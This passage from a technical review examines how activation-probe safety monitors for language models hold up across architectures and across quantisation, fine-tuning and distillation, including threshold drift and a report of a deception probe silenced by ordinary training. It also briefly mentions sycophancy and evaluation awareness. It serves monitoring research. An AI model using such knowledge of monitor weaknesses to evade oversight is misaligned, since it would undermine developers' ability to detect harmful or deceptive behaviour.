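where the weights are positive and add up to 1. As Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*, the weight aᵢ is proportional to exp(u_l·norm(vᵢ)), where u_l is a vector that layer l has learned. An earlier output gets a large weight if it matches u_l. They count every attention or feedforward block as a layer, so the numbers run about twice as high as in the usual count. Kimi K3 uses attention residuals at the scale of a trillion parameters.

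With attention residuals, a signal can nearly vanish from one layer's input and return many layers later, whereas in a running sum, whatever one layer adds is still part of the total at the next layer. For example, suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ only in the output of layer 10, by a vector D, and the attention weights are the same for both kinds of prompt. If layer 11 gives that output a weight of 0.05 and layer 30 gives it 0.6, the inputs for the two kinds of prompt differ by 0.05D at layer 11 and 0.6D at layer 30.

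Readability could therefore jump between neighbouring layers, and a sweep that skips layers would be more likely to miss the peak. A probe could avoid this by reading the output of layer 10 directly. The memory-saving version of the design stores only sums over groups of layers, so the developer would have to record that output as the model computes it.

So far, the equations show only that this is possible. Qin and colleagues compare training loss and benchmark scores, which do not measure how readable the activations are. It is unclear whether anyone has tested a safety probe on a model with attention residuals.

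### State-space models: the residual stream and the recurrent state

A state-space model such as Mamba replaces attention with a memory of fixed size. In each layer, the model updates a recurrent state s after every token t and computes an output y from it:

s_t = A_t s_(t−1) + B_t u_t,
y_t = C_t s_t.

Here u_t is the layer's input, and A_t controls how much of the old state is kept. After some further processing, the layer adds its output to a residual stream, as in a transformer. The residual stream is the obvious place for a probe, but the recurrent state is also a candidate because it is a running summary of the text so far.

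*Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) used small neural networks as probes to compare the token outputs of a frozen Mamba model with its raw recurrent state. One task was to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.253 with the labels when it read the token outputs averaged over the sentence. The correlation was zero when it read the final recurrent state, because it gave the same answer for all 1,043 test sentences.

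Wagh and Singh attribute the failure to the probe's almost constant input, since states from unrelated sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. However, states that similar can still carry a readable signal. For example, the vectors (100, 0.1) and (100, −0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.999998, but the sign of the second number separates them perfectly.

Their other results also suggest that the state held some usable information. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, probes on the state reached 79.0% accuracy, compared with 84.4% for probes on the averaged outputs. They had averaged the state over one of its two dimensions, which may have removed useful detail. The model has only 130 million parameters, far fewer than most models that developers would monitor. The experiment supports trying the outputs first, but it is weak evidence about what a better probe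 could find in the state of a larger model.

Jiang (2026) notes in *Refit the Probe* that a Mamba block returns two vectors, its own output and the residual stream from before that output was added. The activation after the block is their sum, so a developer who saves only the second vector reads the residual stream one block too early. The program gives no warning, and the error was 31% of the activation's length in the middle of the stack and over 90% at either end.

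Jiang also trained four-layer models on tasks with a known correct state at every step. When the models tracked whether the number of ones so far was odd or even, Mamba's answer became almost perfectly readable only at the last layer, while the transformer's became readable gradually across the layers. When they tracked how deeply brackets were nested, the transformer's answer was readable from the first layer, and Mamba's became readable gradually. Developers therefore can't assume that late layers are always the best place to monitor a Mamba model.

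### Detection with Mamba, and hybrid models

*CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) describes the closest thing to a safety monitor here, a detector that looks for inserted text that disrupts a model's recurrent state. A separate Mamba model scans each document before the main model processes it. The detector takes statistics from the outputs of 26 of Mamba's 64 blocks and passes them to a classifier made of decision trees.

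On a test set of résumés, a detector that reads Mamba's block outputs identified altered documents with an F1 of 99.3%, which fell to 91.6% when the inserted text differed in structure from the training examples. The comparison included résumés with harmless insertions in the same places, so the detector could not succeed just by noticing that something had been added. But all the disruptive insertions came from a set of 15 short texts, and the task is much narrower than recognising harmful requests. The result shows that Mamba's block outputs can support a useful detector, but it provides little evidence about the model's recurrent state, which the detector does not read.

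Hybrid models such as Jamba and Nemotron alternate state-space layers with attention layers. The residual stream passes through both, so an ordinary sweep of probes across layers still works, but only the state-space layers have a recurrent state to probe. A sweep that samples every fourth layer might test only one kind of layer if the attention layers also come at regular intervals, so a developer should include neighbouring layers of both kinds. It is unclear whether anyone has compared the two kinds for monitoring, or tested a safety probe on a hybrid model at all.

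### Mixture-of-experts models: reading the routing

A mixture-of-experts model splits its feedforward blocks into many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. A router computes a score zᵢ for each expert from the activation h and selects the K experts with the highest scores. The block's output is

Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(h), with gᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where both sums run over the selected experts and Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i. The model adds the result to the residual stream in the usual way, so a probe there still needs only a layer number. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is an exception because it combines experts with four streams.

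A monitor can also read routing data, such as the router's scores and the number of tokens sent to each expert. If each token goes to eight experts, a 100-token prompt produces 800 assignments per layer regardless of its content. Any information the counts carry about that content must therefore come from how the assignments are distributed among the experts.

*ROUTESCAN* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) detects harmful prompts from how a model divides work among its experts. Its linear classifier uses each expert's share of the work and summary figures for each layer. An auditor can calculate the shares from the number of GPU threads assigned to each expert, without access to the prompt or the model's activations. In a check on OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model, thread counts rose linearly with the number of tokens routed to an expert.

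Across four open models, the detector's AUROC was above 0.91 on kinds of harm absent from its training data and above 0.95 on new jailbreak formats. Routing counts therefore carry a substantial signal about harmful requests, even though they discard token order.

A developer with full access to the model may have little reason to prefer the router's scores to the residual stream. The router is usually a linear map, z = Wh, where h is its input. A linear probe on the scores computes v·z = (Wᵀv)·h, so it is equivalent to a linear probe on h restricted to the directions the router uses. A monitor that uses the selected experts can compute something a linear probe cannot, because choosing the top K is not a linear operation.

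That choice could also make a routing monitor fragile. If two experts score 2.01 and 2.00 and the router can select only one, a tiny update to the model can reverse their order and send the token to the other expert, even though the residual stream has hardly changed. Expert numbers, like positions in an activation vector, have no shared meaning across separately trained models, so a detector built on them would need new training data for each model. A residual-stream probe can also fail in a new model, as one did when researchers moved it to GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI, although such a move changes much more than the routing.

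## What quantisation, fine-tuning and distillation do to a frozen probe

A frozen probe still runs on a quantised, fine-tuned or distilled version of its base model, but it may no longer separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Results from the two most detailed studies seem to conflict on how often this happens. Duan found that light fine-tuning often greatly reduced a frozen probe's AUROC, while Tsatsos found almost no reduction after much heavier training.

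### Quantised and LoRA-tuned models

Duan built four monitors for each of two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first detects harmful prompts from WildGuardMix, and the second detects personal data. The third separates high-stakes from low-stakes synthetic prompts on the same topics. The fourth, which Duan calls refusal-compliance, separates the safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest. Duan used at most 1,000 prompts per monitor, 70% of them for training. Duan read the last token of each prompt, in the model's chat format, at layers 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, and trained five probes per layer on different subsets of the training prompts.

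Duan then applied twelve updates to the models without changing the probes. Five were forms of quantisation. Three were LoRA adapters, one each for general instruction following, safety and removing personal data from text, and three more were the same adapters merged into the weights. The last was QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a quantised model, in this case for safety. A cell is one probe, at one layer of one model, tested before and after one update. Some quantised versions of Gemma were not publicly available, which left 2,520 cells.

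| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
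| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

According to Duan, the gap arises because quantisation methods try to preserve what the model computes, whereas fine-tuning has no such constraint. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* supports the quantisation result in a smaller test, where storing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B's chat version in 8 or 4 bits changed the separation between classes by at most 4.4%. However, a stable probe does not mean that the model is still safe. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous study of compressed models in which a harm probe's intact AUROC did not guarantee that the model still refused harmful requests.

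Merging an adapter into the weights made almost no difference. The LoRA cells with large drops were nearly all the same ones before and after merging, so the new weights cause the damage, however the developer serves them. The merged cells therefore add little independent evidence. The LoRA results come from only three adapters in each of two models. Duan trained the safety adapter with three random seeds, and the median change in AUROC varied by at most 0.024 between them. This rules out a single unusual run as the explanation, but the variation is not small compared with a typical loss of 0.037.

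QLoRA looks the most harmful, but its results are not directly comparable with LoRA's. QLoRA was tested only with a safety adapter, while the LoRA figures also include adapters for general instructions and personal data.

### Which monitors and layers lose the most

The damage varied sevenfold between monitors, counting all twelve updates.

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | Median change in detections at 1% false positives |
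|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | −7 points |
| Harmful prompts | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | −10 points |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | −12 points |
| Refusal-compliance (XSTest) | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | −3 points |

The last column shows why a small fall in AUROC can matter. The typical harmful-prompt monitor's AUROC fell by only 0.024, but at a 1% false-positive rate it missed a further tenth of all harmful prompts.

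The refusal-compliance result is surprising because one of the adapters retrained how the model handles unsafe requests. Fine-tuning a behaviour evidently doesn't always break a monitor for a closely related property. Duan suggests two reasons why the personal-data monitor was so fragile. It detects fine details of the text, which may lie along directions where activations vary little, and some of the updates trained the model specifically on personal data. The second reason cannot fully explain the fragility, because the monitor's AUROC fell by 0.13 to 0.15 under every update in a later set of repair tests, including the safety updates.

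No layer was a safe choice. Quantisation did little harm at any depth, but LoRA caused losses at most of the six layers, and QLoRA's losses were largest in the middle of the model, where developers often place monitors. Losses were concentrated in particular combinations of monitor and layer. Monitors that read the model's reply may be more affected than those that read the prompt. In a check on 12 cells, AUROC fell by 0.082 on the reply and 0.030 on the prompt.

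Duan also trained a predictor to rank monitors by how much an update would damage them, using only information available before the update, such as a probe's original AUROC and the spread of its activations. If a developer could recheck only 30% of cells, using this ranking would catch up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than using simpler rankings. But on a model absent from its training data, the predictor was only slightly better than a table of past averages. It can help developers decide what to test first, but it can't replace testing, even for monitors with a low predicted risk.

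### Repairing the direction without new labels

Duan retrained probes on the updated models in 42 cells to find out whether fine-tuning had removed the signal or only moved it. The median retrained probe recovered 98.1% of the lost AUROC. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues report a similar result for sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a dictionary of features. They found that a base model's features remain relevant in its chat version but that their distribution shifts.

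If the signal has only moved, a developer may be able to bring the activations back to where the old probe expects them. Duan calls this realignment. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and records an old activation h and a new one h′ for each. A map A, fitted to these pairs, should turn h′ into something close to h. The monitor then computes

w·(Ah′) + b = (Aᵀw)·h′ + b.

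The right-hand side shows that the repair just changes the probe's direction to Aᵀw, so the repaired monitor takes no more compute to run than the old one.

Shire and Kim note that Duan does not specify how to fit A. One common method, ridge regression, chooses the A that minimises

Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − Ah′ᵢ‖² + λ‖A‖²,

where λ penalises large entries. With this method, Aᵀw is exactly the direction that ridge regression would find if its task were to predict the old probe's scores, w·hᵢ, from the new activations. The old monitor in effect supplies the labels. It also passes on its mistakes. If it predicts the model's own behaviour, such as whether the model will change its answer to please a user, the repaired monitor learns what the old model would have done.

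Duan tested realignment on 216 cells, using different prompts to fit the maps and to test the probes. The frozen probe needed no repair in 105 cells, and realignment repaired all of the other 111. The standard for success was lenient, as a probe only had to recover half its lost AUROC or rise above 0.70, but the actual recoveries were far better. The personal-data monitor returned to an AUROC of 0.853–0.861, against 0.855 originally, and the harmful-prompt monitor to 0.954–0.958, against 0.951. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes much worse, so the improvement depended on pairing activations from the same prompt.

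Other studies found realignment less reliable. *Fighting the Drift*, an anonymous submission described by Shire and Kim, followed probes through the training of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Realignment closed much of the gap to a refit probe, but sometimes it fell short, and sometimes it did worse than leaving the probe unchanged. In Shire and Kim's own tests, the frozen probes had kept their AUROC, so there was no loss of ranking to repair, and realignment often left the false-positive rate off target.

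Realignment is most useful to a developer who can still run the old model but no longer has the labelled prompts. A developer who still has them can refit the probe without new labels, as long as the labels describe the prompts, and refitting avoids copying the old probe's errors.

### Instruction-tuned and distilled successors

Tsatsos tested heavier updates, using two successors to each of four base models: the version that DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1, and the developer's own instruction-tuned model. The probe, its layer and its input scaling all came from the base model. The table gives AUROC on XSTest prompt types held out from the probe's training, and the angle between the base model's and the successor's directions from safe to unsafe prompts.

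| Base model | Probe on base | Successor | Rotation | Frozen probe | Refit probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| | | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| | | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| | | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.926 | 0.951 |
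| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| | | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.938 | 0.948 |

Moving the probe to a successor changed its AUROC by between −0.011 and +0.027. On OR-Bench, a separate set of prompts with many harmless requests that sound dangerous, it changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. Neither result depended much on choosing a good layer. When Tsatsos moved a simpler classifier, based on class averages, at every layer of every model, the largest loss was 0.030.

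The frozen probes kept their scores partly because the successor models were easier to probe. A refit probe beat the frozen one in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033, so reusing the old probe still lost some of the accuracy available on the new model. The study is also too small to rule out modest losses. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the lower end of the 95% interval is −0.045, and Tsatsos warns that the intervals are too narrow because the test rounds share most of their training prompts.

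Distillation rotated the safety direction by 30 to 35 degrees, about as far as it rotated most of the directions Tsatsos built for comparison. Tsatsos built these 38 directions in the same way as the safety direction, but from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". The direction for prompt length rotated further than the safety direction in every model.

### How much separation a rotated probe keeps

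The size of the angle matters less than one might expect, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose that the activations of each class in the new model form a round cloud with spread σ in every direction, and that a vector D runs from the centre of the harmless cloud to the centre of the harmful one. A probe that reads along D finds the two centres a distance ‖D‖ apart, or ‖D‖/σ in units of the spread. The old probe reads along a unit vector u, at an angle θ to D. Along u, the centres are only

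D·u = ‖D‖ cos θ

apart, while the spread is still σ. The old probe therefore keeps a share cos θ of the separation.

To compare this with measurements, one has to turn AUROC into a separation. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width whose centres are d widths apart, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.93 corresponds to a separation of 2.09. After a rotation of 35 degrees, the old probe would keep 82% of that, or 1.71, and its AUROC would be 0.89. Even under this simple model, then, a large rotation lowers a good probe's AUROC by only about 0.04.

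Tsatsos compared the prediction with the share that each frozen probe actually kept, relative to a probe refit on the same successor.

| Base model | Distilled: predicted | Distilled: measured | Instruction-tuned: predicted | Instruction-tuned: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
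| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

All four probes on distilled models did better than predicted, but the evidence for a general pattern is weak. The interval for the difference excludes zero only for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the instruction-tuned models show no consistent difference.

Real activations do not form round clouds, which could explain departures on both sides. For example, the old direction between the classes might lie along one axis, and an update might turn it by 30 degrees towards a second axis. If the activations spread three times as widely along the second axis as along the first, a refit probe gains little from reading the second axis, and the frozen probe keeps 98% of the available separation. If they spread only a third as widely, the second axis carries a very clean signal that the frozen probe ignores, and the frozen probe keeps only 50% after the same 30-degree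 turn.

The angle also depends on how the activations are scaled. Tsatsos divided each activation dimension by its standard deviation in the base model before measuring angles. Without that step, the cosine for Qwen2.5-Math-7B ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across the test rounds, because a few dimensions with very large values dominated it.

An angle can be misleading without this context. In a simulation, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*) added small perturbations to the embeddings that a safety classifier reads. A drift of about one degree cut the classifier's AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance. But their angle measures how far each embedding moved, while Tsatsos's measures how far the line between two class averages turned. If the embeddings are long and the classes lie close together, moving each embedding by one degree can carry it further than the distance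 between the classes. The perturbations were also artificial, so the result is weak evidence of how often real updates do such damage.

### Why Duan and Tsatsos got different results

AUROC is compressed near 1, so a strong monitor can lose a lot of separation before its AUROC falls by 0.05. By the formulas above, a fall of that size would take a rotation of 36 degrees for the personal-data monitor, 38 for harmful prompts, 45 for high stakes and 50 for XSTest. The monitors' failure rates follow the same order.

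Converting Duan's median AUROCs into separations shows roughly how much of the sevenfold spread comes from the AUROC scale. The personal-data monitor kept about 69% of its separation, and the other three kept between 88% and 92%. Personal data therefore does seem harder to monitor across updates, but the differences among the other three come mostly from the scale.

Another part of the disagreement comes from the data, since the two studies mostly agree on the prompts they share. Tsatsos trained every probe on XSTest, which is also the source of Duan's most stable monitor. That monitor's AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 50 of 630 cells. Even if all 50 came from fine-tuning, that would be 12% of its fine-tuning cells, compared with 43–54% across all four monitors.

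Probes on XSTest can also degrade. Shire and Kim cite work by Bakker and Louizos in which ordinary XSTest probes lost an average of 5.1 to 9.7 points of AUROC after LoRA fine-tuning on refusals. Probes on other data sometimes keep their performance. When Shire and Kim carried probes for WildGuardMix prompts across eleven public updates, AUROC never changed by more than about 0.005, whereas Duan's harmful-prompt monitor, also built on WildGuardMix, had a large drop in over a third of cells.

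The token that a probe reads may explain some of this contrast. Duan used only the last token, Tsatsos averaged over the last eight, and Shire and Kim averaged over the whole prompt or the user's whole message. In one sensitivity test, Shire and Kim switched to the last position in the chat format, and the change in AUROC from the base version of OLMo-2 7B to its first fine-tuned version went from +0.003 to as low as −0.048. They also reselected the layer and regularisation strength, so the token position may not be the only cause. Still, a probe at the last position could well be more exposed to fine-tuning, because a chat model prepares its reply there and fine-tuning changes replies.

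Prompt format may matter for the same reason. Tsatsos fed plain text to every model, including the instruction-tuned ones, while Duan used the chat format. An instruction-tuned model might process plain text more like its base model does, which would make the old probe's task easier. Nobody appears to have tested this directly.

The layer and the method of fine-tuning are weaker explanations. Duan's six fixed layers include some that a developer would not have chosen, but Tsatsos found small losses at every layer. LoRA is not always harmful. When Shire and Kim trained nine adapters on Mistral 7B, the median AUROC loss was only about 0.009. They say they cannot explain why Duan's loss was larger, at 0.037, because the model, data, task and amount of training all differ.

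A fourth result fits the idea that private information is a hard case. Shire and Kim report that Das and Fioretto moved privacy probes from Qwen2.5-7B to its instruction-tuned version and found lower accuracy at most layers. On the same pair of models, Shire and Kim's own probe for harmful prompts went from an AUROC of 0.909 to 0.913. The two results are only loosely comparable, because accuracy can fall when scores shift past a threshold even if their ranking, which AUROC measures, is intact.

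The results give developers good reason to expect a monitor for harmful requests to keep most of its ranking ability after ordinary instruction tuning, especially if it averages over several tokens. They give much less reason to trust a monitor for personal data, or a single-token monitor after narrow fine-tuning.

### How much a probe owes to wording

A frozen probe might keep working after a model update because it mostly detects words in the prompt, which the update doesn't change. Wang, Wei and colleagues found in *False Sense of Security* that probes for malicious requests had learned superficial patterns such as trigger words and the way instructions are phrased. A text-only classifier on the same prompts is therefore a useful baseline, since model updates would not affect it.

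Tsatsos trained several text classifiers. On XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, the best one used short character sequences and had an AUROC of 0.728. The classifier using single words scored 0.679, and the one using prompt length scored 0.508. The base-model probes scored 0.149 to 0.203 higher than the best text classifier, so they were detecting much more than wording.

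The advantage was smaller on OR-Bench, where neither the probes nor the text classifier had any training:

| | AUROC on OR-Bench |
|---|---|
| Text-only classifier | 0.640 |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.669 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.702 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.747 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-32B | 0.840 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, a developer could hardly distinguish the probe from the text classifier, so the probe still working on two successors is weak evidence that those models represent harmfulness in the same way.

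The choice of baseline can also change how good a frozen probe looks. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tested frozen probes on versions of Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning had weakened their safety training. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.824 to 0.942, depending on the layer and the training run. A text-only classifier reached 0.813, so the probes' advantage over it ranged from just 0.011 to 0.129.

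Reliance on wording does not fully explain which monitors survive. Personal data is more directly visible in the wording than any of Duan's other targets, yet its monitor failed most often.

### Supervised tuning moves the direction most

Developers usually instruction-tune a base model with supervised fine-tuning on example replies, then preference tuning on pairs of better and worse replies, and often reinforcement learning after that. Open model families such as OLMo include a checkpoint from each stage, so researchers can see which stage affects a probe most.

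*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looks for a direction in OLMo-3 that separates test prompts from ordinary user prompts, estimating it afresh at each training stage from the same 16 pairs of sentences. The cosine between the base model's direction and the supervised version's was about 0.72 (44 degrees) in the 7B model and 0.83 (34 degrees) in the 32B model. Between any two of the later stages, it was at least 0.998 (under 4 degrees). The probe's AUROC rose after the supervised stage and then levelled off.

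Shire and Kim's results with frozen probes are consistent with this. In OLMo-2 7B and in Tülu 3 8B, a chat model built on Llama 3.1, the training stages after supervised fine-tuning changed AUROC by less than 0.001. *Fighting the Drift* likewise found that most of the gap between frozen and refit probes was already present after the supervised stage.

Probes refit after post-training often do better than probes fit to the base model. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* reports that middle-layer probe accuracy in OLMo-2 7B rose from 78.7% on the base model to 95.3% after supervised tuning, with little further gain in later stages. Wu and Wei found that truth probes made fewer errors on every post-trained version of OLMo-3 than on the base model, whatever the number of labels. A developer who keeps a base model's probe may therefore see no loss in accuracy but still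 miss a sizeable gain from refitting.

Studies of behaviour also suggest that supervised training changes models more than reinforcement learning does. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) compared supervised training with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, in four models, and found that supervised training changed safety, factual accuracy and controllability more. Google DeepMind researchers found that most of Gemini's safety-related properties come from pretraining and supervised tuning, though they caution that this may not hold for other models.

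The evidence that reinforcement learning leaves probes intact is weaker. Tsatsos tested the frozen probe on four checkpoints trained only by reinforcement learning, and its AUROC changed by at most 0.002. But these checkpoints' activations were almost identical to those of the base models (cosines of at least 0.9998), so the test could not show what happens when reinforcement learning changes a model substantially. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* followed a version of OLMo-3 7B through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. Refit probes showed no clear trend, although the share of items the model recalled correctly fell from 59% to 51%.

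Ordinary reinforcement learning has reportedly broken at least one deception probe. *The Probe Went Silent*, a blog post by the pseudonymous bigsnarfdude (2026), describes a result from the *Obfuscation Atlas*, a paper by the research group FAR.AI. Training on a coding task, with no incentive to fool the probe, lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.991 to 0.376 on material unrelated to coding. A score that far below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank honest text as more deceptive than deceptive text. This is a second-hand account of a single experiment, but if it is right, developers need to recheck a probe even when the latest training stage was ordinary reinforcement learning.

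### Does the best layer move after post-training?

Most of these studies keep the probe's layer fixed, so they cannot show whether another layer would have become better. Testing that requires a layer sweep on both the base model and its successor, with the same data.

Shire and Kim's records contain a few such pairs, although they did not set out to compare them. For each model that an update started from, they chose a layer by testing every second layer on WildGuardMix. All the models below have 32 layers.

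| Family | Base | Instruction-tuned or supervised | Preference-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 14 | 16 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 14 | 14 | – |
| OLMo-2 7B | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Tülu 3 8B | – | 14 | 14 |

The best layer moved by at most two layers between the base and chat models, which is the smallest change the sweep could detect. Changing the prompt set moved it just as far in the base Mistral 7B, from layer 14 to layer 12. The prompt format also differed between the base and chat models, which makes the comparison less clean, but this would tend to shift the best layer rather than hide a shift. For harmful prompts in models of this size, post-training seems to leave the best layer roughly where it was.

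*LLM Guardrails Probing*, a public set of probes, gives only weak evidence that training can cause a much larger shift. It lists layer 34 as the best for the base version of Gemma 3 4B and layer 16 for the instruction-tuned version, but the test AUROCs were 0.893 and 0.882, so performance probably varies little across layers. It also has two entries for the base version of Qwen3-4B, with best layers of 36 and 26, so the choice can differ by ten layers even for one model. The labels for the Gemma versions are inconsistent as well.

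Results for steering differ from those for reading. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) searched seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions for the best layer at which to steer them to use analogies. It also recorded the layer after which the analogy direction changes little from one layer to the next.

| Model | Best steering layer: base | Best steering layer: tuned | Direction settles: base | Direction settles: tuned |
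|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 9 | 18 | 20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5 | 18 | 26 | 28 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0 | 16 | 25 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 11 | 18 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18 | 18 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29 | 24 | 32 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 25 | 48 | 46 |

The best steering layer moved by up to 20 layers, while the point where the direction settles moved by at most two. The best steering layer depends on how well each model writes when steered, and the base Gemma models scored poorly at every layer, so their best layers may mean little. The more stable columns describe the activations themselves, which a monitor reads.

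*Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) found a similar split for a grammatical relation in Qwen3 models. Its experiments replaced activations one layer at a time to find where the change most affected the model's answer. In base models, this was the layer where a probe read the relation best, but in instruction-tuned models it was ten layers later. After instruction tuning, the model used the information at a later layer, though a probe could still read it earlier.

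A layer whose own weights barely changed can still give a frozen probe very different activations, because the residual stream carries changes from every earlier layer and small changes can add up. The size of a layer's weight changes is therefore not enough to identify a stable layer. In OLMo-2 13B, *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that supervised tuning changed the early layers' weights least and the final layer's most, about twice as much as the early layers'. But Tsatsos found rotation at every depth, and Duan's QLoRA monitors did worst in the middle layers.

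## Why the alarm threshold drifts when accuracy does not

Tsatsos found that frozen probes often keep nearly all of their AUROC after instruction tuning. But if the threshold T stays the same, the monitor may still raise more false alarms or miss more harmful prompts.

### How a shift changes the alarm rate

In the earlier ten-prompt example, adding 2 to every score tripled the false alarms but left the AUROC unchanged. Multiplying every score by the same positive number also preserves the scores' order but can change how many reach T.

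Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal curve. A threshold T that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, T is 1.03 standard deviations above the new average, and it flags about 15% of harmless prompts. The table adds harmful prompts, whose scores before the update average 2.5 standard deviations higher, with the same spread. In the last two rows, the update also stretches all the scores away from the harmless average.

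| Effect of the update on all scores | False-positive rate | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 57% | 0.96 |
| Up by 1.3 standard deviations | 15% | 93% | 0.96 |
| Down by 1.3 standard deviations | 0.01% | 13% | 0.96 |
| 25% wider spread | 3.1% | 74% | 0.96 |
| 25% wider spread, then up by 0.5 | 7.2% | 85% | 0.96 |

If harmless prompts have an average score of μ₁ and a standard deviation of σ₁ after the update, the false-positive rate is

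1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A change in spread can cancel a shift at one threshold but not at another. For example, if the spread grows by 25% and the average falls by 0.58 of the old standard deviation, a threshold set for 1% still flags 1%, but one set for 5% flags only 3.8%.

A given shift in scores also raises the false-alarm rate proportionally more when the target rate is low, so developers who want very few false alarms are the most affected by small shifts. An upward shift of 0.3 standard deviations raises a 5% false-alarm rate to 8.9%, a 1% rate to 2.1% and a 0.1% rate to 0.26%.

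### Measurements on 16 public updates

The largest study of this problem, by Shire and Kim, covers 16 updates between public checkpoints. For each update, they trained probes for harmful prompts on the older model, set the threshold T to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied the probes and T unchanged to the newer model. They repeated each test with five probes and 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts, using one part of each split to set T and the other to measure the false-positive rate. They say a monitor "fails closed" if that rate at least doubles and "fails open" if it falls to half or less.

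Phase 1 covered seven updates from base models, six to chat versions and one to a newer base model. Most tests used Aegis 2.0, a set of prompts labelled for safety, and two updates had a second test on WildGuardMix.

| Phase 1 update | Prompts | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 to chat | Aegis | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
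| Mistral 7B v0.1 to chat | WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 71.3% → 89.4% | 0.970 → 0.967 |
| Gemma 2 9B to chat | Aegis | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to chat | Aegis | 2.4 | 42.0% → 54.1% | 0.916 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to chat | WildGuardMix | 2.1 | 69.6% → 79.8% | 0.969 → 0.974 |
| Llama 3.1 8B to chat | Aegis | 2.2 | 41.1% → 53.5% | 0.917 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to chat | Aegis | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
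| OLMo-2 7B to chat | Aegis | 3.1 | 38.0% → 57.0% | 0.917 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B (both base) | Aegis | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |

Eight of the nine monitors failed closed. In the worst case, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio of 17.4 is the average of the ratios from the 1,000 divisions, so it differs from the ratio of these two averages.) A service with a million harmless requests a day would get about 141,000 more false alarms each day. The AUROC fell by only 0.0058, which was the largest change in either phase.

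Phase 2 covered nine updates, all tested on WildGuardMix. Eight started from models that had already had some chat training.

| Phase 2 update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
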